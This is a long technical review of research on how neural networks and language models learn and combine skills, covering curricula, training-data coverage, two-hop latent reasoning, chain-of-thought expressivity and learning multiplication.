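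The experiments agree with the theory. Networks that matched its assumptions learned 16-hop chains in stages and 8-hop chains from mixed data. Both tasks used five items. The researchers also trained a more standard transformer on four-hop chains. It succeeded when trained on 100,000 examples split evenly among one-, two- and four-hop chains, but failed when trained only on four-hop chains.

The proof helps the network by fixing in advance the part of each layer that copies information from one position to another. This part contains no information about the hidden permutations, but it determines where each layer stores its result. If it started from zero, it would have no signal to learn from. The proof also requires k to be a power of two.

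Each training stage adds the same amount of learning, one layer's worth, but every stage after the first doubles the number of hops the network can handle. A limit of four extra hops per stage would therefore allow the step from four hops to eight but not the step from eight to 16, even though the network does the same kind of work in both.

### A composite skill that needs its parts

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, built a task where training a system on a single narrow skill alone fails. A developer might hope to train this way because a narrow system may have fewer dangerous capabilities and be easier to verify.

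Each input has four control bits and 64 task bits. Each control bit has its own hidden group of four task bits, and the groups don't overlap. If only one control bit is on, the network must output the parity of that bit's group. If all four are on, it must output the parity of all 16 bits in the four groups. The atomic skills are four-bit parities, and the composite task is the parity of their answers.

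The researchers trained networks with two hidden layers, using 40 different random starts for each kind of training data:

| Training data | Networks that learned the composite task |
|---|---|
| The composite task and its four atomic tasks, in equal shares | 27 of 40 |
| The composite task only | 0 of 40 |

Each network could train on up to two billion examples. Most of the networks that succeeded needed no more than 200 million, a fifth of which (40 million) were examples of the composite task. The networks trained only on the composite task failed even after two billion examples of it, 50 times as many.

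The atomic tasks may help by making the search smaller. There are about 4.9 × 10¹⁴ ways to choose 16 bits from 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose four, and a network that already computes the four smaller parities only needs to combine four values. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the first hidden layer learns the atomic skills and the second combines them. Consistent with this, networks with a single hidden layer learned much more slowly, and only 19 of 40 succeeded. But those networks still did better on the broad data than on the composite task alone, so some of the benefit must come from elsewhere. Including the atomic tasks in the training data helped a great deal but did not guarantee success, since 13 of the 40 deeper networks still failed.

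For developers of narrow systems, the experiment suggests that leaving data out can also make the wanted skill unlearnable. The extra tasks in the experiment were exactly the parts of the composite one, so the result suggests that a narrow system may need to learn the prerequisites of its own task, not that a coding model has to learn Roman history. Michaud and colleagues call the task "fairly contrived" and note that self-driving cars do not need training on a broad collection of text.

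Another option is to train a broad network and then remove what is not wanted. This was difficult because the skills were not in separate places in the network. The researchers trained networks on two composite skills with separate parts, then removed as many neurons as they could while keeping one skill recoverable. A little retraining often brought back some of the other skill too, although this varied with the random start. Removal worked better when they first trained a network further on the wanted skill, with a penalty that pushed the weights of whole neurons towards zero. They could then no longer recover the unwanted skill.

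They also tried to specialise Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, in predicting Python code. Removing components and then retraining took less data than training a model of the same size from scratch or training it to imitate a larger model. However, removing components at random worked about as well as removing those that seemed least relevant to Python. They did not test whether the smaller models had lost their other abilities, so removing components may not have made them narrower.

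This route complicates the small-steps requirement because the developer has to build a broader system than the one they want and then cut it down. Reviewers would have to judge the broad system as well as the final one, since the broad system has the most capabilities.

### Easier examples or the right order

Curriculum learning means training on easier examples before harder ones. The idea is older than modern neural networks. Wies and colleagues trace it to the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who trained animals by rewarding behaviour that came closer and closer to what he wanted. Wang and colleagues cite a 1993 paper by Jeffrey Elman on "the importance of starting small" in neural networks.

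Compared with training on hard examples alone, a curriculum adds easier examples and puts them first. To find out whether the order itself matters, researchers have to train two networks on the same mixture of examples and sort it from easy to hard for only one of them.

In *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs*, Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023) compared training on sparse inputs first with training on an unsorted mixture of sparse and dense inputs. In a sparse input, most bits have the same value. The task was a parity in both cases. They proved that, under certain conditions, a two-layer network that sees the sparse examples first can learn large parities, while a fully connected network that sees the same mixture unsorted can't learn them in the same number of steps, even if it is wider or deeper.

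Parity is easier to learn from sparse inputs because the relevant ones stand out. Suppose the label is x₁x₂x₃ and each input is −1 only 10% of the time, so its average is 0.8. The label times x₁ is x₂x₃, which averages 0.8², or 0.64. The label times an irrelevant input averages 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. With evenly balanced inputs, both averages would be zero. The sparse examples make learning easier even though they include no simpler task or intermediate answers.

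The comparisons separate the two effects:

| Source | What differed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Michaud and colleagues, experiment | Composite task alone, or mixed with its parts in no particular order | 0 of 40 networks learned it alone, 27 of 40 with the parts |
| Wang and colleagues, experiment | Four-hop chains alone, or mixed with shorter ones | Only the mixture worked |
| Wang and colleagues, theory | Short chains first, or all lengths together | Both work with about the same amount of data |
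| Abbe and colleagues, theory | Sparse inputs first, or the same inputs unsorted | Unsorted training needs more steps |

In both experiments, networks succeeded only when the training data included easier examples. The effect of order is less consistent. In Wang and colleagues' task, the network learns the lengths in order without any sorting of the data, because each layer has nothing to learn from until the one below it works. With the sparse and dense inputs, sorting saves training steps, but the theorem doesn't rule out that a network could learn from the unsorted mixture with more training.

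All four comparisons use artificial tasks whose easier parts the researchers knew in advance. Ordinary text mixes easy and hard material without labeling which is which. According to Wang and colleagues, practitioners often train on mixtures because a curriculum with many stages is hard to design. Their theory suggests that a good mixture may work almost as well as a curriculum, but only if it happens to contain the intermediate steps the network needs.

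Apart from any effect on training speed, training in stages gives a safety reviewer set points at which to test the network. In the staged version of Wang and colleagues' task, a reviewer can pause training after the four-hop stage, test the network and decide whether to allow eight hops. If the data includes all the lengths from the start, the network may still learn them one after another, but the developer does not choose where each step ends. The reviewer would then have to watch training closely enough to notice when the network moves on to the next length.

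## Whether networks that know the parts can produce the whole

The networks that Wang, Michaud and their colleagues trained learned a composite task when its parts were also in the training data, but that data always included some examples of the composite task itself. Compositional generalisation is more demanding because the network must succeed on combinations it never saw. Researchers test for it in three ways, shown here with string functions f, g and h:

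- **A new combination.** The network trains on f(g(x)) and g(h(x)), and the test is f(h(x)).
- **A longer combination.** The network trains on chains of two functions, and the test is f(g(h(x))).
- **A skill practised only alone.** The network trains on h(x) and f(g(x)), and the test is f(h(x)). This is closest to Evans's test, in which a speaker meets a new name in a single sentence.

If h never appeared in training, the network could not have learned what h does, so a failure on f(h(x)) would not show whether it can compose functions.

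### From SCAN to larger models

In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that classical symbolic programs are built to reuse familiar parts in new arrangements, while neural networks are not guaranteed to do so. Russin and colleagues trace the doubt that networks can do this to that argument.

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested this doubt in 2018 with SCAN, a dataset in which a network translates simple English commands into sequences of actions, such as "jump twice" into two jumps. Chen, Miller and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information* that recurrent networks and transformers scored almost perfectly on examples like those in training but had difficulty with unfamiliar structures.

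Russin and colleagues describe two ways researchers have tried to overcome this. One is to design the network to favour reusable parts. The other is metalearning, which trains a network on many small learning problems to give it practice at solving new ones. They also present findings that suggest pre-training on large amounts of text is partly a form of metalearning.

Larger networks may also be better at combining skills. A theory by Arora and Goyal, summarised in *Skill Neologisms* (Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2026), predicts that giving a language model ten times as many weights doubles the number of skills it can combine with the same competence.

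In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) varied the amount of data, the number of concepts and the share of combinations that the data contained. They found that more diverse data improved generalisation in vision models, but more data alone did not. Seeing more combinations pushed the models towards an additive code, in which the representation of a red cube is roughly a "red" part plus a "cube" part. If such a code were exact, 19 well-chosen combinations of ten colours and ten shapes would determine the representations of all 100. Two existing vision models, DINO and CLIP, did better than chance on new combinations but were far from perfect, which suggests that their codes are only partly additive.

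### Chains of five functions

Nobody knows exactly which combinations were in a large pre-trained model's training data. Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers* by training small transformers from scratch on an artificial task.

Each input was a string of six symbols from an alphabet of ten. Each function was a lookup table that replaced every symbol with another, never sending two symbols to the same one. A chain had five slots, and each slot had four functions of its own plus the identity, which leaves the string unchanged. This gives 20 functions and the identity, and 5⁵ = 3,125 possible chains. The network read five labels naming the functions, then the string, and wrote out the new string after each step.

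A 12-layer transformer trained on 30 to 100 of these chains was almost perfect on average across all 3,125. The training chains are at most about 3% of that total, so they can't explain the high average.

Ramesh and colleagues trained another network only on the parts, the 21 chains with at most one active function. It failed to generalise and did especially badly on chains with four or five active functions. Training on chains with exactly two active functions was not enough either. Networks handled most of the 3,125 chains only if the training chains had at least three active functions.

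The network writes out each step, so it only has to find the next label, apply the matching function to the latest string and write the result. Training on single functions covers the lookups, but not applying one active function to the output of another.

Networks did not always learn short chains before long ones. A network trained on 25 random chains did better on chains with many active functions than on chains with few. A safety reviewer who expected it to learn the simplest tasks first would have been wrong. Only 21 of the 3,125 chains have fewer than two active functions, so a random sample of 25 will usually contain none of them.

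Ramesh and colleagues also point out that testing each atomic skill is enough to find out what a model can do if it can't compose its skills, but not if it can. Here, developers who trained a network on 100 chains would have got one that could also perform about 3,000 chains they never trained it on.

### Measuring coverage

One explanation for these results is that coverage decides the outcome, and in particular whether training shows each function in the positions and contexts where the test will use it. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, measure this with the KL divergence. For each of the k slots in a chain, they compare how often each function appears there in the test and in training, then take the average:

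D = (1/k) Σ KL(test frequencies in slot i ‖ training frequencies in slot i).

D is zero when the frequencies match and infinite if a function occurs in a test slot where it never appeared in training. A similar measure compares how often each pair of functions appears side by side.

These measures fit the five-slot experiment well. In the single-function data, each slot holds the identity in 17 of the 21 chains, compared with one in five across the full set, so D is about 0.87. No two active functions appear side by side, so the measure for pairs is infinite. But 30 random chains will contain almost every function in its slot and about 71% of the possible neighbouring pairs, and a hundred will contain about 98% of the pairs. A tiny share of all possible chains therefore contains most of the local combinations, which may be enough for a network that writes out its steps.

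Ramesh and colleagues also tested chains with functions outside their usual slots. If any of the 21 functions can go in any of the five slots, there are 21⁵, or 4,084,101, chains. Networks trained only on functions in their usual slots failed on rearranged chains. Adding 100 rearranged chains to the training data helped, but accuracy still fell as more functions moved. This also fits the coverage explanation. There are 441 possible ordered pairs of functions, and 100 chains contain only 400 neighbouring pairs, so many of the possible pairs probably never appeared.

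Pruthi and colleagues tested the explanation more directly by varying coverage while keeping everything else similar. They trained three-layer transformers on six functions and made some functions increasingly common in certain slots during training but rare there in the test. Accuracy fell steadily as this mismatch grew, both for networks that wrote out steps and for networks that gave only the final string. With a random 80/20 split of chains of equal length, the networks that wrote out steps were almost perfect.

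Performance on chains of different lengths also depended partly on coverage. In one test, every training chain had six active functions and one identity in seven slots. The networks that wrote out steps did well on chains with about six active functions and worse on chains with far fewer. If the identity is equally likely to be in any slot, D is 0.07 for chains with five active functions and 1.28 for chains with one. However, identities padded every chain to seven slots, so this experiment didn't test prompts longer than any in training.

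### Which combinations are really new

A held-out combination may be equivalent to one the network saw in training. Sorting a string and then taking its most common letter gives the same result as taking the most common letter and then sorting it, because a single letter is already sorted. Pruthi and colleagues call such chains equivalent. A network that learned one could answer the other by recognising it as the same task, without combining anything.

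They found that direct networks depend heavily on having seen equivalent chains in training. With random lookup tables, where no two chains were equivalent, direct networks scored zero on new chains of every length from two to six, even though they had trained on 80% of the chains. The networks did much better with ordinary string functions such as sorting and filtering, which produce many equivalent chains. For chains of six such functions, accuracy was 4% when no test chain had an equivalent in training and 70% when all of them did.

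The score depends heavily on the definition of "equivalent." For the 4% figure, two chains counted as equivalent if they agreed on at least 1% of inputs. When the researchers required agreement on 95% of inputs, networks scored 84% on a test set that had no equivalents in training by that definition, but many of the test chains were still partly equivalent to training chains.

In earlier work, Ramesh's direct networks had a low average score across the 3,125 chains, but not zero. Pruthi and colleagues think the score was above zero partly because the average included the training chains, and partly because identity steps make some chains equivalent.

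Something similar happened with a larger model on real programs. Pruthi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B, an open language model with eight billion weights, to predict the outputs of programs from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark. Accuracy rose substantially if the training data included other programs that did the same job, but only slightly if it did not. Replacing the function names with random strings did not remove this difference. The programs differed in many other ways, so Pruthi and colleagues do not claim that doing the same job is the only cause. They recommend counting a combination as unseen only if the overall function it produces was absent from training.

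### Several language skills in one text

Language skills have no slots and no exact answers. SKILL-MIX, a benchmark by Yu and colleagues, tests whether a model can use several named skills, such as metaphor and syllogism, in a short text on a given topic. A stronger model then checks whether each skill is present.

In *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024), researchers also used SKILL-MIX to produce training data. They fine-tuned two open models, LLaMA-2-13B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct, on texts that had earned full marks. Here is how often Mistral's texts showed every requested skill, according to GPT-4, with ranges across three evaluation settings:

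| Skills requested | After training on one-skill texts | After training on one- and two-skill texts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94–97% | 97–98% |
| 2 | 43–64% | 65–85% |
| 3 | 10–20% | 26–46% |
| 4 | 3–5% | 13–17% |
| 5 | 0–4% | 3–10% |

Training on pairs of skills also improved the model's performance on larger combinations. Its success rate roughly doubled for three skills and at least tripled for four. But it still failed at least 90% of the time when asked to combine five, so training on pairs fell far short of teaching it to combine any number of skills.

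The researchers left some skills out of every training text that combined several skills. These skills appeared in training only on their own, so the model had to combine them with others for the first time in the test.

After training on single skills, Mistral could combine two skills about half the time, whereas Ramesh's networks could not combine functions after similar training. This is probably because Mistral's pre-training data contained many texts that both use a metaphor and make an argument. Coverage is hard to test in pre-trained models like Mistral because the researchers controlled only the last and smallest part of the training data.

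### Skills learned separately

Berthon and colleagues tried to add skills to a language model one at a time without changing its weights. Their method uses soft tokens, which are lists of numbers that the model processes like words. They adjust these numbers through training until adding the tokens to a prompt helps the model perform a particular skill. They call these tokens "skill neologisms" and usually use 20 per skill.

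The researchers started with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion weights. They fine-tuned it on seven operations on strings of digits, including sorting and adding one to every digit, and on chains of up to three of these operations. They then froze the model and taught it two new operations. SHIFT turns 472 into 247 by moving each digit one place to the right and the last digit to the front, and INV-POL replaces odd digits with 0 and even ones with 1. For each new operation, they used 100,000 training examples that combined it with all but one of the old operations. They tested whether the model could also combine it with the one left out.

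Coverage made a large difference. The total number of examples was the same in every row:

| Longest chain in training | INV-POL with the omitted operation | SHIFT with the omitted operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 operation | 36% | 46% |
| 2 operations | 60% | 72% |
| 3 operations | 85% | 72% |

Results varied widely around the averages. The 36% for INV-POL has a standard deviation of 44 percentage points, so its success depended heavily on which operation was missing.

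But coverage can't explain why their soft tokens generalised better than LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of additional weights inside the model. Both methods used the same examples and were almost perfect on combinations like those in training, but only the soft tokens succeeded consistently with the omitted operation, and LoRA did worst. Berthon and colleagues suggest that the tokens generalise better because they can store so little. In support of this, accuracy on new combinations fell when the researchers used many more than 20 tokens.

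Tokens trained separately also worked together. With the tokens for both SHIFT and INV-POL in its prompt, the model could combine the two operations, and did so much better than with up to 100 examples of each instead. In a small SKILL-MIX test, Berthon and colleagues taught Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct two forms of argument, modus ponens and statistical syllogism, using 300 texts for each that did not include the other form. On 50 requests for both forms at once, the combined tokens achieved high accuracy.

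The base model could already chain operations, so the tokens only added a new operation. Twenty tokens contain only about 15,000 numbers and change none of the model's weights, but they add a skill that the model can combine with others in ways nobody has tested.

### Skills shown only in the prompt

A model can also learn a skill from examples in its prompt, with no further training. In *Do Large Language Models Have Compositional Ability?*, Xu, Shi and Liang (2024) gave models examples of two simple tasks, then asked them to do both at once. In one case, an asterisk meant "capitalise this word" and brackets meant "swap these two words". GPT-4 and Claude 3, leading models at the time, each got the simple tasks right but failed when an input had both marks.

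The researchers tested nine open models from the Llama and Mistral families more thoroughly:

| Composite task | Prompt shows only the simple tasks | Prompt shows the composite task |
|---|---|---|
| Capitalise a word and add one to a separate number | 57–99% | 98–100% |
| Capitalise two words and swap them | 0–42% | 66–100% |
| Replace two words with their opposites and swap them | 0% | 0–37% |
| Combine two arithmetic operations | 0–5% | 4–13% |

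Models did best when each operation applied to a different part of the input. The prompts contained no examples of the operations combined, so a model doesn't always need to see a combination to perform it, although its pre-training data may have included something similar. Xu and colleagues invented the notation to make such overlap less likely.

The capitalise-and-swap task gives the clearest evidence that models can fail to combine skills they already have. Models were almost perfect at both parts, and most did well once the prompt showed how to combine them. The arithmetic task is weaker evidence because many models struggled with its parts and examples of the composite task hardly helped.

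Larger models were not reliably better. The 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2 scored 37% on capitalise-and-swap, compared with 7% for the smallest version. But in the first Llama family, the 65-billion-weight model scored 13%, lower than the 13-billion-weight model's 30%.

Ramesh and colleagues found a similar advantage when operations affect different things. Their direct networks could combine a lookup table, which changes the symbols, with a rearrangement, which changes their positions. After training on 250 of the 625 possible pairs, the networks could handle all 625. This appears to be an exception to Pruthi's finding about direct networks, since each pair produces a different overall function.

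*Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* tested 12 open models, including DeepSeek and Llama 3.3 models with about 70 billion weights, on prompts with examples of both the simple tasks and the composite one. Adding composite examples improved accuracy on nine tasks, but adding simple ones usually reduced it. Llama-13B's accuracy fell by 7.5% when the number of examples of each simple task rose from two to 30. Models often performed only one of the operations, and did so more often when the prompt had more examples of that operation.

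Asking for intermediate steps did not solve the problem. In one case, a model had to replace each word in "Grow Respect" with its opposite and then swap the words. It correctly wrote "Shrink Disrespect", but then it swapped the words and took their opposites again, which gave "Respect Grow". It had matched the second step to examples of the whole task. Writing out the steps lowered average accuracy for five of the 12 models.

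The researchers then labelled each example with the step it belonged to and marked the missing steps with question marks. A swap example became an example of the second step with the first step unknown. This raised average accuracy across the 12 models to 73%, compared with 67% with ordinary written steps and 64% with no written steps. The prompts contained the same examples with and without the labels, so coverage can't explain the improvement, and the models had evidently failed to connect the unlabelled examples.

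A theorem in the same work shows how this information can reduce the number of examples needed to learn a task. For a task with T steps, a learner that treats the task as one unknown function needs a number of examples roughly proportional to T, while one that knows which step each example belongs to needs a number that grows only with the logarithm of T. The theorem shows that such a learner exists, but not that language models learn this way.

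### When coverage is not enough

Ramesh and colleagues gave the same training data to another kind of network, the LSTM, which reads a sequence one item at a time and updates a fixed-size memory. After training on 50 chains with written steps, several LSTMs were almost perfect on those chains. On unseen chains, the best scored only 28.8%, compared with 10% for guessing. A single-layer transformer could generalise from the same data.

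The researchers examined the one-layer transformer to find out why. At each step, attention picked out the label of the next function and the symbol to change, and the following layer looked up the result. This mechanism works for any chain, including ones the network has never seen. An LSTM has no attention, so it has to keep all the labels in memory as it writes. Coverage seems to help only if the network can use each part independently of the chain in which it learned it.

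Even a transformer that performs individual tasks well can fail to combine them. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B with LoRA to transform sentences, for example by turning a statement into a question or putting it in the passive voice. The model's output was exactly right for 96.4% of single transformations. The training data also included pairs of transformations, and the test used new pairs of the same transformations. If the training data included A after B and B after C, the test might include A after C.

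When the model had to produce both steps itself, it got none of the new or familiar pairs exactly right, so its failure on new pairs is little evidence about composition. The comparison is more useful when the researchers supplied the result of the first transformation. The model was then right on 82.7% of familiar pairs but only 4.9% of new ones.

The model had only one familiar transformation left to apply, in a position where it had already practised it, so neither a lack of skill nor a lack of practice in that position can explain the failure. The model may have learned to treat a label such as "A+C" as the name of a single task instead of two instructions. Chen and colleagues similarly suggest that a model can treat a pair as one longer transformation, and they note that their training set was small. Ramesh's networks, by contrast, saw each function alongside many others, so memorising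 whole chains would have been less useful than learning what each label meant.

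## Composing inside the network and composing in writing

Writing out intermediate steps helped Ramesh and colleagues' networks handle new chains of functions. Those steps give a network more computation as well as a place to keep its results.

### A fixed number of layers

A transformer with L layers turns its input into an output by computing

layer_L(... layer₂(layer₁(input)) ...).

Each layer processes all positions in the text at once, so a longer prompt adds parallel work but no sequential steps. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, so it produces the first token of its answer after 32 rounds of calculation, whether the question is easy or hard.

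A layer can do the work of more than one operation. For example, Wang and colleagues' five-layer construction followed 16 hops by joining results in pairs. But nobody knows how to shorten every calculation this way, and most theorists believe that some can't be.

Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, survey results that make this precise by comparing transformers with circuits of logic gates. The depth of a circuit is the longest path from an input to the output. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve with a polynomial number of gates, where each gate computes "not", "and", "or" or "majority" (whether more than half of its inputs are 1). For inputs of length n, suppose a transformer has a fixed number of layers and stores its numbers with a precision of about log n bits. These are its limits:

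| Tokens written before the answer | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About n | Everything computable in time proportional to n, and nothing that needs more than about n² |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

The last two rows assume simplified attention that averages over the best-matching positions and ignores the rest. According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023), a transformer that writes about n steps can also recognise every regular language, meaning every pattern that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can check.

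The proofs show how writing helps by constructing a transformer that imitates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that moves a head along a tape and reads and writes one symbol at a time. Each token records one step of the machine. To take the next step, the transformer adds up the recorded movements to find the head's position, then looks up the symbol the head last wrote there. Each pass does the same bounded amount of work, and the text serves as memory.

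A forward pass therefore does a limited amount of computation on the text, and a chain of thought repeats that pass many times. If Llama 3 8B writes 100 tokens, its computation can run through up to 3,200 layers in sequence. Only the chosen token returns from the top layer to the bottom. Later passes can also read internal results from earlier positions, but each layer can use only what the layers below it produced.

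These theorems are about which functions some setting of the weights could compute, not which ones training will find. They are also less conclusive than they seem, because nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. In experiments on four arithmetic problems, though, *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that transformers could handle the three inherently serial ones only by writing intermediate steps.

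### Two facts and no writing

Two-hop questions are the simplest test of composition inside one forward pass. A model has learned that A leads to B and that B leads to C, and must give C from A without writing B. To name the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", it has to identify John Lennon internally and then look up his spouse, Yoko Ono. This takes only two lookups in sequence, so limited expressivity would not explain a failure in a model with dozens of layers.

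A correct answer can come from a shortcut. Asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, a model might answer "United States" because her name often appears near those words in its training data. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues therefore left out questions whose first and last items might have appeared together in the training data.

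In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) avoided shortcuts by inventing the facts. For example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on 693 such pairs of facts. For 450 pairs, the training data also included two-hop questions, answered both directly and with written steps, so that the models could learn to combine the facts. They then tested the models by asking where the spouse was born in each of the other 243 pairs.

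The models had learned the separate facts and did well when they could write the spouse's name first. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. The two models for which the researchers could measure it gave the right city about the same probability as a city picked at random from the other answers.

The order in which the model stores the facts may explain the failure. If it stores Hay's birthplace in an earlier layer than Russ's marriage, then by the time it has found Hay, the calculation has already passed the layer with the birthplace. But random placement would put about half the pairs in a usable order, so storage order could not explain a complete failure by itself. Balesni and colleagues also trained the first facts into the lower layers of Llama and the second facts into higher ones, and the model still failed. Training a middle layer to represent the spouse's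 name worked for the training questions but did not help with new ones.

Their other experiments had better results. They taught Llama that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. In pre-training, the model had learned who created Scala. Across 17 sets of facts like this, it answered about 20% of two-hop questions correctly without writing anything first. It could recall more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, so perfect composition would have given roughly 64%. Llama could also sometimes combine two invented facts if they had appeared in the same training document or were both in the prompt.

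Putting the facts in the prompt doesn't guarantee that a model will combine them correctly. *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that language models tended to guess when the prompt also contained distracting statements. A three-layer transformer trained on such prompts guessed for a long time during training too, before its accuracy jumped to 100%.

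### Which facts a network can combine

Balesni and colleagues suspected that a network represents Hay in one form when "Hay" is the answer but needs a different form to start another lookup from Hay. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found evidence for something close to this. They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on a large set of artificial facts. Some also appeared in two-hop training examples, while the rest appeared only on their own.

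| First fact | Second fact | Accuracy on new two-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| Also seen in two-hop examples | Also seen in two-hop examples | Perfect after long training |
| Seen only alone | Also seen in two-hop examples | Rises later, but only partly |
| Also seen in two-hop examples | Seen only alone | Near chance |
| Seen only alone | Seen only alone | Near chance |

The outcome depends on the second fact. The network had usually worked out B by the fifth layer, so it had to use the remaining layers to get from B to C. But when it learned "B leads to C" as a single fact, its lower layers found C and its upper layers only had to turn that result into a word, so the upper layers weren't trained to look up C from an internal representation of B. Consistent with this, a linear formula could predict the network's final state from its fifth-layer state for single facts, but much less well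 for two-hop questions.

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, tested the same problem in ordinary English. They trained small models on biographies of 100,000 fictional people, each with a friend and an enemy, and asked questions such as when someone's friend was born. A model that answered 97% of single-fact questions scored about 1% on these two-step questions.

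The researchers then added two-hop statements about some of the people to the pre-training data, in nine combinations of formats. Accuracy on questions about those people reached 76% with the best combination, but accuracy for people who appeared only in their own biographies stayed at 1–2% with every combination. On their own, the statements helped only when they left out the friend's name, perhaps because the test questions left it out too. None of the models could answer three-hop questions.

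Karmim and colleagues conclude that a model must see people in two-hop contexts during pre-training before it can combine facts about them. But they can't tell from their data which of the two hops requires this exposure, because friends and enemies always came from the same group as the person in the question. If Zhang and colleagues are right, the model lacked practice with the second fact. The 76% may also overstate how well the model combines facts, since the added data already contained two-hop statements about the people in those questions.

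Other results suggest that a network doesn't need two-hop examples of a particular fact to combine it with others. Zhang and colleagues gave the upper layers extra training on single facts, presented as internal representations instead of words, and accuracy improved substantially in the two rows that had been near chance. They also trained a looped network, which runs the same layers a second time on the output of the first pass. Because the same weights handle both lookups, a fact learned for one is available for the other, and the looped network generalised in all four cases. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) reports success from changing only the data. It places single facts at the position in the sequence where the network would normally do the second lookup, and GPT-2-like models then combine facts that were absent from their two-hop training.

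All three of these 2026 studies used small networks, and Karmim and colleagues' largest had 774 million weights. The studies show how particular kinds of training data lead to failure or success, but not how often today's much larger models compose facts internally. Longer chains are probably harder for networks of any size. Karmim and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks learned to answer k-hop questions in one pass, but needed exponentially more data as k grew.

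### Learning to multiply without writing

Multiplication has been another standard test. In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Dziri and colleagues tested language models on multi-digit multiplication and on dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by building up from smaller cases. Performance fell sharply as the problems grew. Raju and Netrapalli recount in *A Model of Errors in Transformers* (2026) that these experiments led some to suggest that language models lack the expressive power to compute compositional functions.

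Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, give a different explanation for one such failure. Number the digits of a and b from the right, starting at 0. To find digit k of the product, compute

ĉₖ = (sum of aᵢbⱼ over all pairs with i + j = k) + the carry from digit k − 1.

The last digit of ĉₖ is digit k of the product, and the rest is the next carry. For 12 × 34, ĉ₀ is 2 × 4 = 8. Then ĉ₁ is 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, which gives a 0 and a carry of 1, and ĉ₂ is 1 × 3 plus the carry, which is 4. The answer is 408. When both numbers have four digits, the fourth digit from the right depends on ten products of single digits, so a network that answers immediately has to gather information from many positions.

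Bai and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on 80,800 four-digit multiplications. With ordinary training, the network got about 1% of the answers and 81% of the individual digits right. It learned the digits at both ends of the answer but never the four in the middle. A 12-layer network did no better. A much larger network may do better, since Bai and colleagues mention a separate study in which a model with two billion weights reached 95%.

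The same two-layer design reached 100% with a method that Deng and colleagues introduced in 2024. Training begins with examples that show the whole written calculation, such as 12 × 4 = 48, 12 × 30 = 360 and the running total of 408. At each later stage, the researchers delete eight more tokens from the start of the calculation. By the end, the examples contain only the two numbers and their product, and the network has to do the intermediate steps internally.

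Bai and colleagues found that the trained network's first layer combined pairs of digits and stored the results at different positions in the text. The second layer collected the results it needed for each digit of the answer. A linear formula could read ĉₖ from this network's internal state much more accurately than from that of the network with ordinary training.

They then tried a training target that rewarded the network for representing ĉₖ internally. With this target, the network reached 99% accuracy with no written steps at any stage. The target made learning possible, much as intermediate answers did in Wies and colleagues' parity task. A two-layer transformer is therefore expressive enough to multiply four-digit numbers, but ordinary gradient descent had failed to find the right weights.

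*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes the difficulty of learning multiplication to the way researchers write the numbers down. In a single line of digits, the digits that must be paired are far apart. If they form a two-dimensional grid with a cell for each pair, every step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells, and a network with 321 adjustable values can do it. The grid specifies which digits to pair, which is part of what Bai and colleagues' network had to learn. The finding is therefore better read as another example of Clark and Thornton's point, that a helpful recoding can make a hard problem easy, than as a rival explanation of Bai and colleagues' result.

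### Noise as the cause of failure

Models that write out their steps still fail on long tasks, and the limits on a single pass do not explain why. In January 2026, Raju and Netrapalli proposed that small errors in attention accumulate. Each step of a task such as addition requires only a few tokens from the text, but the model also gives a little weight to irrelevant tokens, and longer tasks have more of them. Once the total error is large enough, the model writes a wrong token.

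They treat the largest error during a task as a random vector with q components, each drawn from a bell curve whose width grows in proportion to the length of the task, c. The model succeeds if the vector stays shorter than some threshold. This gives the accuracy

a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2),

where γ(x, y) is the integral of tˣ⁻¹e⁻ᵗ from t = 0 to t = y, and Γ(x) is the same integral taken to infinity. The number r measures the noise, and q is roughly the number of wrong directions in which the model might plausibly go. Both depend on the model and the prompt.

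For q = 2, the formula simplifies to a = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)). If r is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200. If a model instead had a constant, independent chance of error at each step and also scored 63% at length 100, it would score 80% at length 50 and 40% at length 200. Raju and Netrapalli report that the constant-rate formula does not fit their data well.

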